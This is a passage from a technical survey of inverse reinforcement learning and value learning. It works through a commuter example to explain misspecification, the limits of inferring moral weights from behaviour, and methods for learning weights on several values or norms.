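A Bayesian prior avoids such sharp exclusions, but the trips never correct its assumptions about how the weight is split between noise and schools. If the designer considers every split equally likely, the probability that noise weighs less than 5 minutes is 5/8 before the first trip and is still 5/8 after the thousandth. That probability is the designer's opinion about drivers in general. The designer could reasonably base it on other evidence, such as a survey with separate questions about noise and schools, as long as nobody presents the result as something learned from the driver's trips.

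### Keeping every candidate

The remaining option is to keep every weighting that fits and choose an action that is acceptable under all of them. For most decisions in the old city this sacrifices nothing, because all the weightings lead to the same choice. Where they differ, as on the new road, the machine also has a good reason to ask the driver before using the road for the first time.

If the machine can't ask, it needs a rule for acting when the weightings disagree, and "be cautious" is too vague. Taking the road by the railway carries a noise penalty equivalent to between 0 and 8 minutes, while avoiding it adds 5 minutes of travel. A machine that minimises the worst possible outcome will avoid the road, since 5 is better than 8. A machine that minimises its greatest possible regret will take it, because taking the road is at most 3 minutes worse than avoiding it (if the noise penalty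 is 8), while avoiding it could be 5 minutes worse than taking it (if the penalty is 0). Both rules depend on the assumption that the weights on noise and schools can't be negative. Without it, a noise penalty of 18 and a *bonus* of 10 for passing a school would also fit the record, and the worst case would have no limit.

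## What if the demonstrators are not near-optimal?

The ambiguities so far arise even when the demonstrator chooses exactly as the method assumes. Real drivers depart from that assumption because they misjudge traffic, drive out of habit and lose patience, and a method that doesn't account for this will infer values from their errors. This mismatch between how the method assumes people choose and how they actually choose is called *misspecification*. How much it distorts the inferred values depends largely on whether the errors are random or systematic.

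### Random and systematic error

A driver who errs at random sometimes takes the worse road, but less often when more is at stake. Over many mornings her breach rate stabilises, and the rationality parameter, beta, accounts for her lapses. Systematic errors push her choices in the same direction every time, so observing more mornings only increases confidence in the wrong estimate.

Each driver in this table makes a different systematic error. The last column gives the weight that a designer who didn't know about the error would infer from the inequalities or the KKT conditions.

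| Error | What happens | Inferred weight |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | She thinks the school street is closed and sits in a jam, though the street would save 15 minutes | *w* is at least 15 |
| Habit | She turns onto the main road without checking the traffic, even when the school street would save 15 minutes | *w* is at least 15 |
| Short-sightedness | She takes the school street because it moves freely at first, but a queue at the far end makes it 2 minutes slower | *w* is at most −2, as if she liked breaking the rule |
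| Temptation | Each evening she resolves to avoid the school street, and each morning she takes it to save 8 minutes | *w* is at most 8 |
| Limited skill | She tries to pass the school at 30 km/h but drifts up to 34 | 3.1 seconds per km/h, though she wanted no excess at all |
| Unconsidered option | In a jam she takes the school street (16 minutes), unaware that a new ring road takes 17 | *w* is at most 1 |

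The first two drivers have the same record as someone who greatly respects the rule. The last is a case of *choice-set misspecification*, in which the designer is wrong about the options the demonstrator was choosing between. If the designer leaves out the ring road, as the driver did, her trip shows only that *w* is at most 15. The designer can also mistake a lack of choice for respect for the rule, for example if a gate closes the school street at drop-off time but the designer's map shows it as open. Freedman, Shah and Dragan studied such mismatches and, according to Skalse and Abate, showed that in some cases they can be catastrophic for the inference.

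### Beta and the weight

Random error is easier to deal with, but the inferred weight still depends on how much of it the designer assumes. The driver who breaches on 10% of mornings with 4 minutes at stake had a weight of 6.2 minutes at a beta of 1 and 8.4 at 0.5, and at 0.1 it would be 26. A designer who assumes she is careless must conclude that the rule matters a great deal to her, because otherwise she would breach more often.

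As in the last section, a second breach rate at a different saving determines both *w* and beta. If she breaches on half the mornings when the saving is 8 minutes, *w* is 8 and beta is about 0.55. Two parameters can always fit two such rates, so testing the model requires a third. With these values, she would breach on 90% of mornings when the saving is 12 minutes. If she breaches on only 60% of them, the model is wrong about how she chooses.

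Some errors pass every test of this kind. Suppose she perceives only half the minutes saved. With *s* for the true saving, her log-odds of taking the school street are

beta × (*s*/2 − *w*) = (beta/2) × (*s* − 2*w*)

The same data now give a *w* of 4 and a beta of 1.1. These values predict exactly the same breach rate at every saving as a *w* of 8 and a beta of 0.55, so observing more choices between the two roads could not distinguish the explanations. But a machine that measures time correctly would behave differently under each. For a real saving of 6 minutes, it would avoid the school street if *w* is 8 and take it if *w* is 4.

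The designer could get another kind of evidence by asking her how much time she thinks the school street saves, or by putting accurate journey times on her dashboard. If she then starts using the street for 6-minute savings, she had been underestimating them.

### Can behaviour alone separate values from biases?

The halved minutes are an instance of a general problem that Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) formalize in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by two unknowns, her reward function *R* and her *planner* *p*. The planner turns any reward into a policy and contains all her rationality, ignorance and bias. Her behaviour reveals only the resulting policy, π = *p*(*R*). To make the learner's task as easy as possible, they assume that it already knows her policy and environment perfectly.

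Every reward function still fits, because one possible planner produces π whatever the reward. Here are five pairs that all predict the trips of the driver who uses the school street only when the main road is jammed:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Picks the best trip | −minutes − 10 × breaches |
| Picks the worst trip | minutes + 10 × breaches |
| Follows this routine whatever the reward | 0 for everything |
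| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action in her routine, 0 for any other |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action in her routine, 0 for any other |

In the last section, a noisy street without a school would have separated the effect of noise from that of the school. Watching this driver in a new city would not separate these pairs, because her turns there only add to the routine, and every pair can account for them. The possible loss is also large. Using a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any policy a machine follows, there is some reward under which that policy's loss is at least half the worst loss any policy could suffer.

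Scientists often deal with this much freedom by preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the object. Their argument has four steps:

1. Given any pair that fits, a short instruction ("apply the planner to the reward") produces the policy.
2. Given the policy, another short instruction produces any of the last three pairs in the table.
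3. Each of those three is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that fits.
4. Reversing both the planner and the reward also takes only a short instruction, so the driver who picks the worst trip by reversed values is about as simple as the one who picks the best trip by her own.

Simplicity therefore can't even distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a realistic account of a person is far more complex than the three degenerate pairs, so a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong answer. A realistic planner has to include the size of every bias. They give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, changes what people will pay for something. The planner would have to include anchoring and also specify why it seems stronger for chocolate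 than for wine. People also disagree, both across and within cultures, about what counts as a bias. In one experiment, some participants changed their minds about which answer was rational after hearing an argument for one of them.

The four steps are a proof if the programming language can express those instructions briefly. The claim about realistic accounts is a conjecture, as Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge, and the case for it is weaker. A full description of human bias is long, but so is any program that reproduces human behaviour. If a reward and a flawed planner generate the behaviour, the shortest program for it may contain both, and the degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer than the true one. Similarly, in physics, a "theory" in which the initial conditions list every event and the laws do nothing fits all the data, yet physicists still rely on simplicity to choose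 between theories.

This objection gives little help in inferring moral weights, though. The reversed pair is still about as simple as the original, and the more plausible rivals are usually close in complexity too. Halving the perceived minutes, for example, adds only a few characters to a program. Simplicity would slightly favour the driver who sees time accurately, but that is no reason to believe that she does.

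A better reply is to start with a few minimal assumptions about the planner and the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that the rest can then be inferred from enough data. They call these assumptions *normative* because some of them concern what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which we can't learn from observation. They also point out that people constantly judge one another's wants and mistakes, and often agree, so people must already share such assumptions.

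In the driver's case, three modest assumptions are enough to find *w*: her reward depends only on minutes and breaches, she wants to save time, and she picks the option that is better by her own values more often than the worse one. These assumptions exclude every pair in the table except the first. The weight *w* is then the time saving at which she breaches in half of cases, here 8 minutes, whatever pattern her errors follow.

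But the third assumption is false of the driver who perceives half the minutes. When the school street would save between 4 and 8 minutes, she usually refuses a trip that is better by her own values, and her choices don't reveal the mistake. Support for the assumption has to come from other evidence, such as studies of how well drivers judge time. That is feasible for a commute, but it is much harder to establish whether someone who gives nothing to distant strangers cares little about them or fails to picture their situation. People dispute exactly that, and an assumption strong enough to settle the dispute would largely determine the weight before anyone looked at the person's behaviour.

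### Which errors the standard models tolerate

A designer who assumes one of the usual models of choice needs to know how wrong it can be before the inference fails. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) study a learner that has unlimited data but assumes a different model from the one that produced the data. They count the inference as successful if every reward that fits the data is equivalent to the true one. Two rewards are equivalent in the weaker sense if they have the same best policies, and in the stronger sense if they rank all policies in the same order.

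The Boltzmann-rational model tolerates the most error. It correctly identifies the best policies for any demonstrator who takes every action at least occasionally and the best actions most often. This condition is close to the third assumption about the driver, and the proof shows that no weaker condition is enough. For the whole ranking of policies to be right, both this model and the maximum-causal-entropy model can be wrong only about beta. The optimality model tolerates no error, even if only the best policies need to be right.

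A wrong beta is harmless as long as the data include more than one time saving and the designer doesn't also fix the scale of the weights. Suppose the designer fixes only beta and fits both weights to the two breach rates. A beta of 1 gives 0.55 per minute and 4.4 per breach, while a beta of 0.5 gives 1.1 and 8.8. A breach is worth 8 minutes in both cases. The driver's weight moved from 6.2 to 8.4 in the earlier example because the designer had fixed both beta and the value of a minute.

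None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate prove this for any model of choice whose predictions do not change under potential shaping and *S*′-redistribution, which are changes to a reward that do not affect the ranking of policies. They found the discounting result surprising because designers usually pick the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, and it can be hard to determine afterwards which one a demonstrator used.

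The inferred weight can depend heavily on the discount factor γ that the designer assumes. Suppose a delivery driver earns a reward of 5 for entering a school street, but three steps later the children come out, and driving past them carries a penalty of *w*. She enters on half the days, so the reward and the discounted penalty must be equal, which gives *w* = 5/γ³. The inferred weight is 6.9 if the designer assumes a γ of 0.9, 9.8 if γ is 0.8, and 40 if γ is 0.5.

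Inference distorts the weight in the same way when the designer's probabilities differ from the ones the demonstrator believes, whichever of them is mistaken. Suppose a commuter is indifferent about a 4-minute saving because she thinks she has an even chance of meeting children. Her penalty for meeting them is then 8 minutes. If the true chance is 10% and the designer uses that figure, the inferred penalty is 40 minutes.

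These negative results concern exact equivalence, and Skalse and Abate expected a nearly correct discount factor to give a nearly correct ranking. This holds in the delivery example, where using a γ of 0.89 instead of 0.9 changes the weight from 6.9 to 7.1, but that example has only one unknown weight. Their later theorem gives reason to doubt the expectation when the reward can take any form. It shows that rewards fitting the old data can differ by the maximum amount after a tiny change in the dynamics. They also note that the negative results may not hold when the designer restricts the reward. For instance, if only one transition carries any reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are best. For moral weights, this favours a short list of features with a definite place in the model over a flexible reward, as long as the list is right.

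### Modelling the errors

Because the standard models allow for so little error, some researchers have tried to model the errors explicitly. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) models false beliefs and temptation. Armstrong and Mindermann describe this line of work as using Bayesian inference to estimate a person's biases and preferences together.

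The usual model of temptation is hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward or penalty by 1 + *k* × delay. Suppose the driver's regret over a breach is as bad as losing 16 minutes, but she feels it only 12 hours later, when she thinks back on the day, and *k* is 0.1 per hour. The evening before a trip, a saving of 8 minutes is 12 hours away and counts as 8/2.2 = 3.6. The regret is 24 hours away and counts as 16/3.4 = 4.7, so she resolves to take the main road. At the junction, the saving counts in full, as 8, and the regret counts as 16/2.2 = 7.3, so she turns into the school street. A method that doesn't model this discounting would conclude that *w* is at most 8.

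With the model, other behaviour becomes informative. Suppose she sometimes leaves home by a back road that never passes the junction and takes 2 minutes longer than the main road. A near-optimal driver would have no reason to do this, so an ordinary method would treat it as random error. But when she considers the trip the evening before, she values the extra 2 minutes at −2/2.2 = −0.9 and the breach they prevent at −1.1. Her detour is therefore evidence of a high weight. Taking 16 rather than 8 as her weight still requires the normative assumption that her evening valuation of the breach reflects her values and her morning valuation is a lapse.

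Evans and colleagues' human data came from observers who were asked to interpret the same choices as the model. These observers also attributed the choices to systematic errors. This supports Armstrong and Mindermann's point about shared assumptions, but it doesn't show that the observers were right about what the choosers wanted.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) compared many models of bias from psychology, using simulated people whose true rewards they knew. Skalse and Abate report that wrong models of choice led to large errors in the inferred reward, and that the errors shrank as the models became more accurate. Chan, Critch and Dragan also found that a known bias can make behaviour more informative than perfect rationality would. In the school street example, if a driver who judges time accurately refuses to save 4 minutes, the designer learns that *w* is at least 4, and repeated refusals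 add nothing. But if a driver doubles every saving in her head on mornings when she is flustered, and the designer knows which mornings those are, then refusing 4 minutes on such a morning shows that *w* is at least 8, and accepting shows that it is at most 8. The designer sees how she responds to an apparent saving of 8 minutes, which the roads never offer. A designer who didn't know about the bias would learn less from the refusal and would wrongly take the acceptance to show that *w* is at most 4.

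Knowing the demonstrator's bias is the hard part, and Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn it from data. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a promising first try and describe two ways to make it possible. One is to start with a noisily rational planner and let it adapt to the demonstrator's behaviour, assuming her own planner is not too far from rational. The other is to train the planner on tasks whose rewards are already known.

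The second could reveal that the driver perceives only half the minutes she saves. A study could pay her a pound for each minute saved, on roads with no school, and charge a fee for the quicker road. If she is indifferent when the fee is £4 and the road saves 8 minutes, she perceives the 8 minutes as 4. Since she is also indifferent when the road by the school saves 8 minutes, *w* is 4. This works if she misjudges time in a paid study the same way she does on her way to work.

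Shah and colleagues also used simulated demonstrators, and their results were mixed. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong one, but it required replacing an exact planning algorithm with an approximate one that a neural network could learn. This replacement lost more accuracy than learning the bias gained. Skalse and Abate summarise the study as finding significant practical challenges. Together, these studies make a reasonable case for modelling a few well-documented biases by hand, but none of them measured whether the method recovers a real person's values.

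### Randomness that varies from place to place

Bui, Mai and Jaillet (2022), in *Weighted Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make a smaller change to the standard model. A single beta makes a driver about equally erratic everywhere, but taxi drivers may choose more carefully in some parts of a city than in others. Their method learns a number μ(*s*) for each state along with the reward, and the probability of an action is proportional to

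exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*)/μ(*s*))

A large μ makes choices in that state more random, so 1/μ acts as a local beta.

The human data were 1,832 taxi trips in Borlänge, Sweden. Bui and colleagues fitted both the ordinary and the weighted method to 80% of the trips and predicted the rest. The predicted routes matched an average of 89.3% of each real route with the weighted method and 87.6% with the ordinary one, and the share of trips with a match of at least 90% rose from 63.5% to 67.1%. Nobody knows the taxi drivers' true rewards, so this test could only measure prediction. On simulated grids, where the true reward was known, the weighted method recovered better policies than the ordinary one mainly when it had 16 or fewer demonstrations.

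A flexible beta can improve predictions without improving the estimated weights, because varying beta can explain behaviour that would otherwise be evidence about *w*. Suppose the driver breaches on 10% of mornings at a junction where doing so saves 4 minutes, and on 30% at another where it saves 6. With a single beta, these rates give a *w* of about 7.3. With a separate beta for each junction, any *w* above 6 fits. Bui and colleagues limit this freedom by making μ depend on the features of a state. Their method still models only the amount of randomness in each state, so it could not detect that a driver underestimates every saving.

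### Demonstrators limited by their controls

A demonstrator may also choose well but be unable to carry out her choice. Li, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *When a Robot Is More Capable than a Human*, give the example of a joystick that moves a robot arm along only one axis at a time. Even a skilled operator's demonstrations will be slow and jerky, because of the joystick rather than random error. When demonstrators are merely noisy, the best behaviour is somewhere in the data and the method has to find it, but here it may be missing because the operator had no way to show it.

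One method learns from the demonstrations how close each state is to the goal, ignoring the demonstrator's actions, and rewards the robot for getting closer. When the robot passes through unfamiliar states, the method estimates how close they are to the goal from the familiar states before and after them on the robot's path. In one test, a planning program that could move only up, down, left and right crossed a grid in 32 steps. A robot that could also move diagonally learned from this single demonstration to cross in 25.2 steps on average, close to the minimum of 24, while every other method took more than 32.

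Programs also supplied most of the other demonstrations. For one task, picking up a cube, people provided them by using a game controller to move a simulated arm along one axis at a time. After training, a real arm finished the task in 12 seconds, compared with 100 seconds when it was trained simply to copy the demonstrations.

The method learns progress towards a goal, and Li and colleagues say it needs a clearly defined goal state. The method has no term for anything the demonstrator avoided on the way. Given the commuter's trips, it would treat the main road as a slow route to work and could send the car past the school.

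Methods for inferring hard constraints make the opposite assumption, treating a detour as evidence of a prohibition. From the same demonstration on the grid, they could conclude that diagonal moves are forbidden. Which reading is right depends on whether the joystick allowed diagonal moves, and the recorded path doesn't include that information. Likewise, the designer has to find out which alternatives were open to the demonstrator, and whether she knew about them, before counting her detour as respect for a moral rule.

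## How are weights on several values or norms learned?

The commuter's moral concern was a single rule, and anyone could count her breaches. Many of the reasons people give for a choice, such as fairness or sustainability, are harder to measure, and several usually bear on the same choice. A designer needs a way to measure how fair or sustainable each option is before she can weigh these considerations.

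### Meaning first, then weight

In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) divide the problem into two stages. The first stage learns what each named value means in a particular domain, as a function that scores any trajectory by how well it serves that value. They call these functions together the *grounding*. The second stage learns from a demonstrator's behaviour how much weight she gives to each score. Her *value system* is the ranking of all trajectories by their weighted total scores.

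An optimal demonstrator's choices leave the options she rejects unranked, so the first stage relies on comparisons instead. An expert looks at two trajectories, τ and τ′, and gives a number *y* between 0 and 1 for how much better τ serves the value. The method assumes that

*y* = exp(*A*(τ)) / (exp(*A*(τ)) + exp(*A*(τ′)))

where *A* is the score, and it trains a neural network until its predictions match the expert's numbers. Reward models for language models use the same formula, but there it gives the chance that a rater prefers one answer. Here it expresses a degree of preference: a *y* of 0.57 means that the scores differ by 0.3, and a *y* of 0.69 means that they differ by 0.8. A plain ranking would give only the order of the trajectories, and the second stage also needs the distances between them. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that if the network fits every comparison exactly,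 and a chain of comparisons links all the trajectories, the learned scores differ from the true ones only by a constant, which affects no comparison.

The second stage is the maximum-entropy fitting loop with the value scores as its features.

The method rests on several assumptions:

- The designer already has a list of all the relevant values.
- Everyone means roughly the same thing by each value.
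- A trajectory's score on a value is the sum of the scores of its steps.
- A demonstrator's overall preference is a weighted sum of the scores, and no weight is negative.
- Demonstrators choose by these values, and anything else only breaks ties.

The weighted sum excludes hard constraints. The last assumption also means that a commuter's wish to get to work quickly has to be listed as its own value, such as efficiency.

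### A weight needs a unit

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues illustrate the model with a driver who can take a short route through a congested city centre or a slightly slower one by motorway. Efficiency is minus the travel time, and sustainability is minus a cost for the fuel. The driver gives efficiency a weight of 2 and sustainability a weight of 1.

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total |
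|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Motorway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

She takes the motorway, although the city route is more efficient and she gives efficiency the larger weight. Compared with the motorway, the city route gains 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 from efficiency but loses 0.8 from sustainability.

Now suppose the designer records fuel in a unit four times as large. The sustainability scores become −0.5 and −0.3. With weights of 2 and 1, the totals are −4.1 for the city centre and −4.5 for the motorway, so a machine would take the city route. Raising the weight on sustainability from 1 to 4 reproduces the driver's choice. The change of unit makes her seem to care twice as much about sustainability as about efficiency, instead of half as much, though neither she nor her choice has changed.

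Saying that efficiency matters twice as much to her is therefore meaningless unless we also give the units. The exchange rate between the two quantities is meaningful because it doesn't depend on the choice of units. In either version, she would accept one more unit of travel time to save two of the original units of fuel. The commuter's *w* was easy to interpret because it was already an exchange rate, in minutes per breach.

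Fairness and compassion have no natural unit, so the unit has to come from the experts' comparisons. When experts can't give *y* directly, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that people rate each trajectory on a numerical scale and that the designer calculate *y* from the ratings. But ratings out of 10 are spread roughly twice as widely as ratings out of 5, so the same demonstrator's weight on the value would be about half as large with the 10-point scale. Anyone who publishes a weight on fairness would therefore also have to publish the rating scale.

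### Firefighters and the roads of Shanghai

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested both stages on simulated demonstrators. In the first test, a firefighter in a burning high-rise chooses among actions such as evacuating the occupants or containing the fire. The two values are professionalism, which means following good practice, and proximity, which means saving as many lives as possible even in dangerous conditions. After 10,000 comparisons for each value, the learned scores ranked more than 98% of random pairs of trajectories in the same order as the true scores, whatever weights were used to combine the two values. The second stage then recovered the weights of six different firefighters to within about 0.002. For example, it returned 0.601 and 0.401 for true weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

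The second test used 714 road segments from a map of Shanghai and three values: sustainability (fuel), comfort (a penalty that rises with speed) and efficiency (time). The method learned the scores almost perfectly and found weights that reproduced the routes of all ten simulated drivers, but some of those weights were far from the true ones. One driver's true weights were 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency, but the method returned 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. A designer using these weights would wrongly conclude that this driver cared about sustainability.

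This happens because fuel use and travel time tend to rise and fall together, like the school and the noise. The error does show up on routes the driver would not take. When Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues compared random pairs of trajectories, the learned weights for this driver gave the wrong preference in 5% of cases.

Conditions were favourable in both tests. The simulated demonstrators chose by a weighted sum, as the method assumes, and the second stage received their exact policies instead of a limited sample of trips. The firefighters also varied their choices at random in the way the maximum-entropy model predicts, which helps explain why their weights were recovered so precisely. The drivers always took their best route, so their choices revealed less about their weights. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that experiments with real data on sequential decisions remain to be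 done.

### When norms conflict

Some norms concern the order of events. For instance, a driver who scrapes a parked car should not leave until she has left a note. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, write norms in *linear temporal logic*, which adds a few operators for time to ordinary logic, because they think that rewards express such norms poorly. G means "always", F means "at some point", X means "at the next step" and U means "until". The norm about the note becomes

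G(scrape → (¬leave U note))

or "always, if you scrape a car, you do not leave until there is a note". The norms themselves are given in advance, and the method infers how important each one is from what the demonstrator does when she can't obey them all.

Learning the weights of norms requires a measure of how badly a trajectory breaks each norm. Kasenberg and Scheutz use the smallest number of time steps that someone would have to delete for the rest of the trajectory to obey the norm, with later steps discounted. If a van spends three steps in a school street, deleting those three leaves a trajectory that obeys "never be in a school street", so the violation is 3 before discounting. The total penalty for a trajectory is the sum of its violations, each multiplied by the weight of the norm. Kasenberg and Scheutz concede that how bad it is to break a real moral norm probably doesn't depend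 mainly on how long the violation lasts. Under "never hurt anyone", a serious injury inflicted in one step would count as a smaller violation than a mild discomfort that lasted for ten.

For any set of weights, the method constructs a policy that favours actions with a low expected violation cost, using the same exponential form as the Boltzmann-rational model. It then measures how far this policy, π_w, is from the observed one, π_o, by their relative entropy (another name for the Kullback–Leibler divergence) in each situation:

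*D* = Σ π_o(*a*) ln(π_o(*a*)/π_w(*a*)), summed over the actions *a*

If the demonstrator always takes the main road and the weights give that action a probability of 0.5, the divergence at the junction is ln 2, or 0.69. Weights that give it a probability of 0.9 reduce the divergence to 0.11. The objective sums these divergences, again with discounting, over the situations that the observed policy leads to. The algorithm adjusts the weights step by step to reduce this sum. The weights must be non-negative and add up to 1.

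Kasenberg and Scheutz assume that the demonstrator follows her norms optimally, so everything she did in a situation was permissible. They simplify the observed policy in this calculation by giving equal probability to every action she took at least once in that situation. As a result, the method, like inverse optimization, can't distinguish a driver who breaches on 10 mornings in 100 from one who breaches on 90.

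They tested it on a grid of nine cells. The simulated demonstrator starts in the bottom-left corner and has two norms: always be in the "good" cell at the top left, and never be in the "bad" cell between her starting cell and the good one. Moves fail 20% of the time. Her behaviour depends on the ratio of the second norm's weight to the first's.

| Behaviour | Ratios that produce it | True ratio | Recovered ratio |
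|---|---|---|---|
| Goes straight through the bad cell | Below 1.82 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Goes round it through the centre | 1.82 to 9.5 | 3 | 2.1 |
| Goes round it along the right-hand side | 9.5 to 14 | 11.5 | 11.0 |
| Gives up on the good cell | Above 14 | 15.7 | No weight on the good cell |

From ten short episodes for each row, the method always found a ratio in the correct range, but not the exact ratio. Such demonstrations can only narrow the ratio to a range, as with the commuter's first two choices. Kasenberg and Scheutz also included two decoy norms, "never be in the good cell" and "always be in the bad cell". In the first three cases, the decoys received almost no weight, and the machine's policy matched the demonstrator's. In the fourth, "never be in the good cell" received a weight of 0.066, and the machine's policy was wrong in some cells.

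The running time grows exponentially with the number of norms, which Kasenberg and Scheutz say makes the method impractical for real systems.

### Switching between a moral policy and a task policy

A machine usually has a task as well as norms to respect, and designers have combined the two in different ways. Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, train two complete policies and switch between them. One learns the task by ordinary reinforcement learning. The other learns from demonstrations of acceptable behaviour, by inferring a reward with IRL and then optimising it. A third component, the orchestrator, looks at the current situation and decides which policy picks the next action. It learns to make the choice that maximises

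λ × (value under the demonstrated reward) + (1 − λ) × (value under the task reward)

where the user sets λ between 0 and 1.

They tested this on the video game Pac-Man, in which the player earns points for eating dots, for winning and for eating ghosts while they are "scared". A rule against eating ghosts stood in for a moral norm. The demonstrations came from a program that was trained with a penalty of 1,000 points per ghost eaten and made a random move 3% of the time to imitate human error. The task policy scored an average of 1,676 points a game. The policy learned from the demonstrations averaged 1,269 points, close to the 1,370 possible without eating ghosts, and ate 0.03 ghosts a game.

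The agent's behaviour changed abruptly as the user raised λ. It ate many ghosts when λ was 0.215 or less and almost none when λ was above 0.22. For moderate values of λ, the orchestrator used the demonstrated policy whenever a ghost was scared and the task policy the rest of the time, when the agent could not break the norm. This design was chosen over adding the two rewards together because anyone watching can see which policy is in use at each moment.

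A rough calculation explains the sudden change. Eating a ghost earns 200 points in the task but about −930 under the learned reward. If only these immediate rewards count, eating a ghost stops being worthwhile when 930λ exceeds 200(1 − λ), at a λ of about 0.18. The observed threshold is a little higher, presumably because the orchestrator's choices also depend on later rewards.

The figure of −930 depends on how Noothigattu and colleagues rescaled the learned weights, so it doesn't measure how strongly the demonstrator objected to eating ghosts. They matched the weights' total size to that of the game's own rewards, and a different scaling would have moved the threshold. The learned reward also got the proportions wrong. It made eating a ghost about four times as bad as losing the game, while the demonstrating program's penalty made it at most twice as bad. The machine learned from the demonstrations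 to avoid eating ghosts, but how much it would give up to do so depended on the user's λ and the rescaling.

Switching between policies also limits which compromises are available. Suppose the fastest route passes the school and the most cautious one is a 40-minute detour. An orchestrator at the junction can follow one policy or the other. A machine that optimises a combined reward could take a 20-minute road that neither policy would choose.

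### Combining rewards by asking questions

*MORAL* (multi-objective reinforced active learning; Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022) combines rewards instead of policies. It first infers a separate reward from each demonstrator's trajectories, using a discriminator like the one described for language models. It then uses a person's answers to questions to set the weight on each reward.

The method starts with a range of possible weightings, all equally likely. While the machine trains on the average of these weightings, the method collects pairs of trajectories from the machine's behaviour. It picks the pair that should rule out the most weightings, asks a person which trajectory they prefer, and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. Suppose one demonstrator's reward favours helping people and another's favours cleaning. Trajectory A scores 3 for helping and 1 for cleaning, and trajectory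 B scores 1 for helping and 3 for cleaning. Someone who gives helping a weight of 0.8 and cleaning 0.2 would prefer A with log-odds of 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2, or 77% of the time, and someone with the opposite weights would prefer A 23% of the time. If these are the only two candidates and start out equally likely, an answer of "A" raises the probability of the first weighting from 50% to 77%.

The rewards have to be on a common scale here too, because if one reward had very large values, a single answer would rule out far too much. Peschl and colleagues divide each reward by the total that its own demonstrator's policy earns under it. This is a sensible fix for the calculation, but it puts a mildly concerned demonstrator and a passionate one on the same scale. Any difference in how much the demonstrators care then has to come from whoever answers the questions.

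In the first test of MORAL, a simulated agent on a small grid could earn a task reward by standing at a fire extinguisher or could rescue six lost people. It learned about rescuing from 50 demonstrations. A program answered MORAL's questions about which trajectory was better, always preferring the one with more rescues and using time at the extinguisher to break ties. After 25 questions, the agent rescued an average of 5.76 people and spent about 40 of its 75 steps at the extinguisher. A standard method that learns one reward from comparisons alone rescued 5.62 people but spent only about 12 steps at the extinguisher, even after 1,000 questions. That method had neither the demonstrations nor the task reward to start from, so the gap is better evidence of how much they help than of how well MORAL asks its questions.

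A second test examined questioning more directly, on a larger grid where the agent could deliver packages, help people or clean tiles. The answers to its questions followed a target ratio among the three tasks. The final behaviour came close to the target for most ratios, and questions chosen for their information value worked better than random ones. Results got markedly worse when 10% of the answers were random. Peschl and colleagues used only programs to answer the questions, and people's answers are likely to contain at least some errors.

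### When demonstrators disagree

Most of the methods so far treat the demonstrations as coming from one person. Noothigattu and colleagues expect real demonstrations to come from people with different ideas of acceptable behaviour, but leave this problem to future work. Methods differ in how they treat this disagreement.

Suppose one driver's penalty for using the school street is 5 minutes and another's is 15, and both always choose correctly by their own weight. When the street saves between 5 and 15 minutes, the first driver uses it and the second doesn't. If the designer pools equal numbers of trips from each, with savings spread evenly around 10 minutes, half the trips in that range will use the street. The fitted weight is then 10, with a low beta, which makes a disagreement between two consistent people look like one person's carelessness. A machine with a weight of 10 will use the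 street to save 12 minutes, which the second driver would think wrong, and avoid it when it would save 8, which the first would think pointless. If the second driver contributes more trips, the fitted weight moves towards 15, although driving more often gives that driver no extra moral authority.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues learn separate weights, which keeps the 5 and the 15 apart so that people can see the disagreement and argue about it. The machine still needs one policy, and combining the weights requires a scale that is comparable between people. They have not yet tested a way to do this for sequential decisions. Separate weights can also make a disagreement about what a value means look like a disagreement about how much it matters. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues note that fairness can mean a balance of give and take, or an equal division of work. If the grounding uses equal work,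 a colleague who cares deeply about give and take will appear to put little weight on fairness.

MORAL settles disagreement between demonstrators by asking one person questions. If the method is given the two drivers' rewards, a transport manager's answers could place the machine's weight anywhere between 5 and 15, and a different manager's answers might place it elsewhere. The designer has moved the moral decision from the demonstrators to the person answering, which may be appropriate if that person has the authority to decide.

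The answers can't move the weight outside that range, because MORAL only mixes the demonstrators' rewards and never gives one a negative weight. Peschl and colleagues found the same effect with vases that the agent could break. Both demonstrators avoided the vases, and the agent still learned to break fewer when every answer favoured the trajectory with more breakages. They point out that this protects against malicious answers only if all the demonstrators' rewards lead to safe behaviour. If both drivers were reckless, a careful manager couldn't correct them. Adding a task reward that ignores the norm weakens the protection, since a reward for minutes alone would extend the range of weights down to 0. Similarly, the agent in the delivery test broke more vases when the answers put more emphasis on deliveries.

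### Value weights for language models

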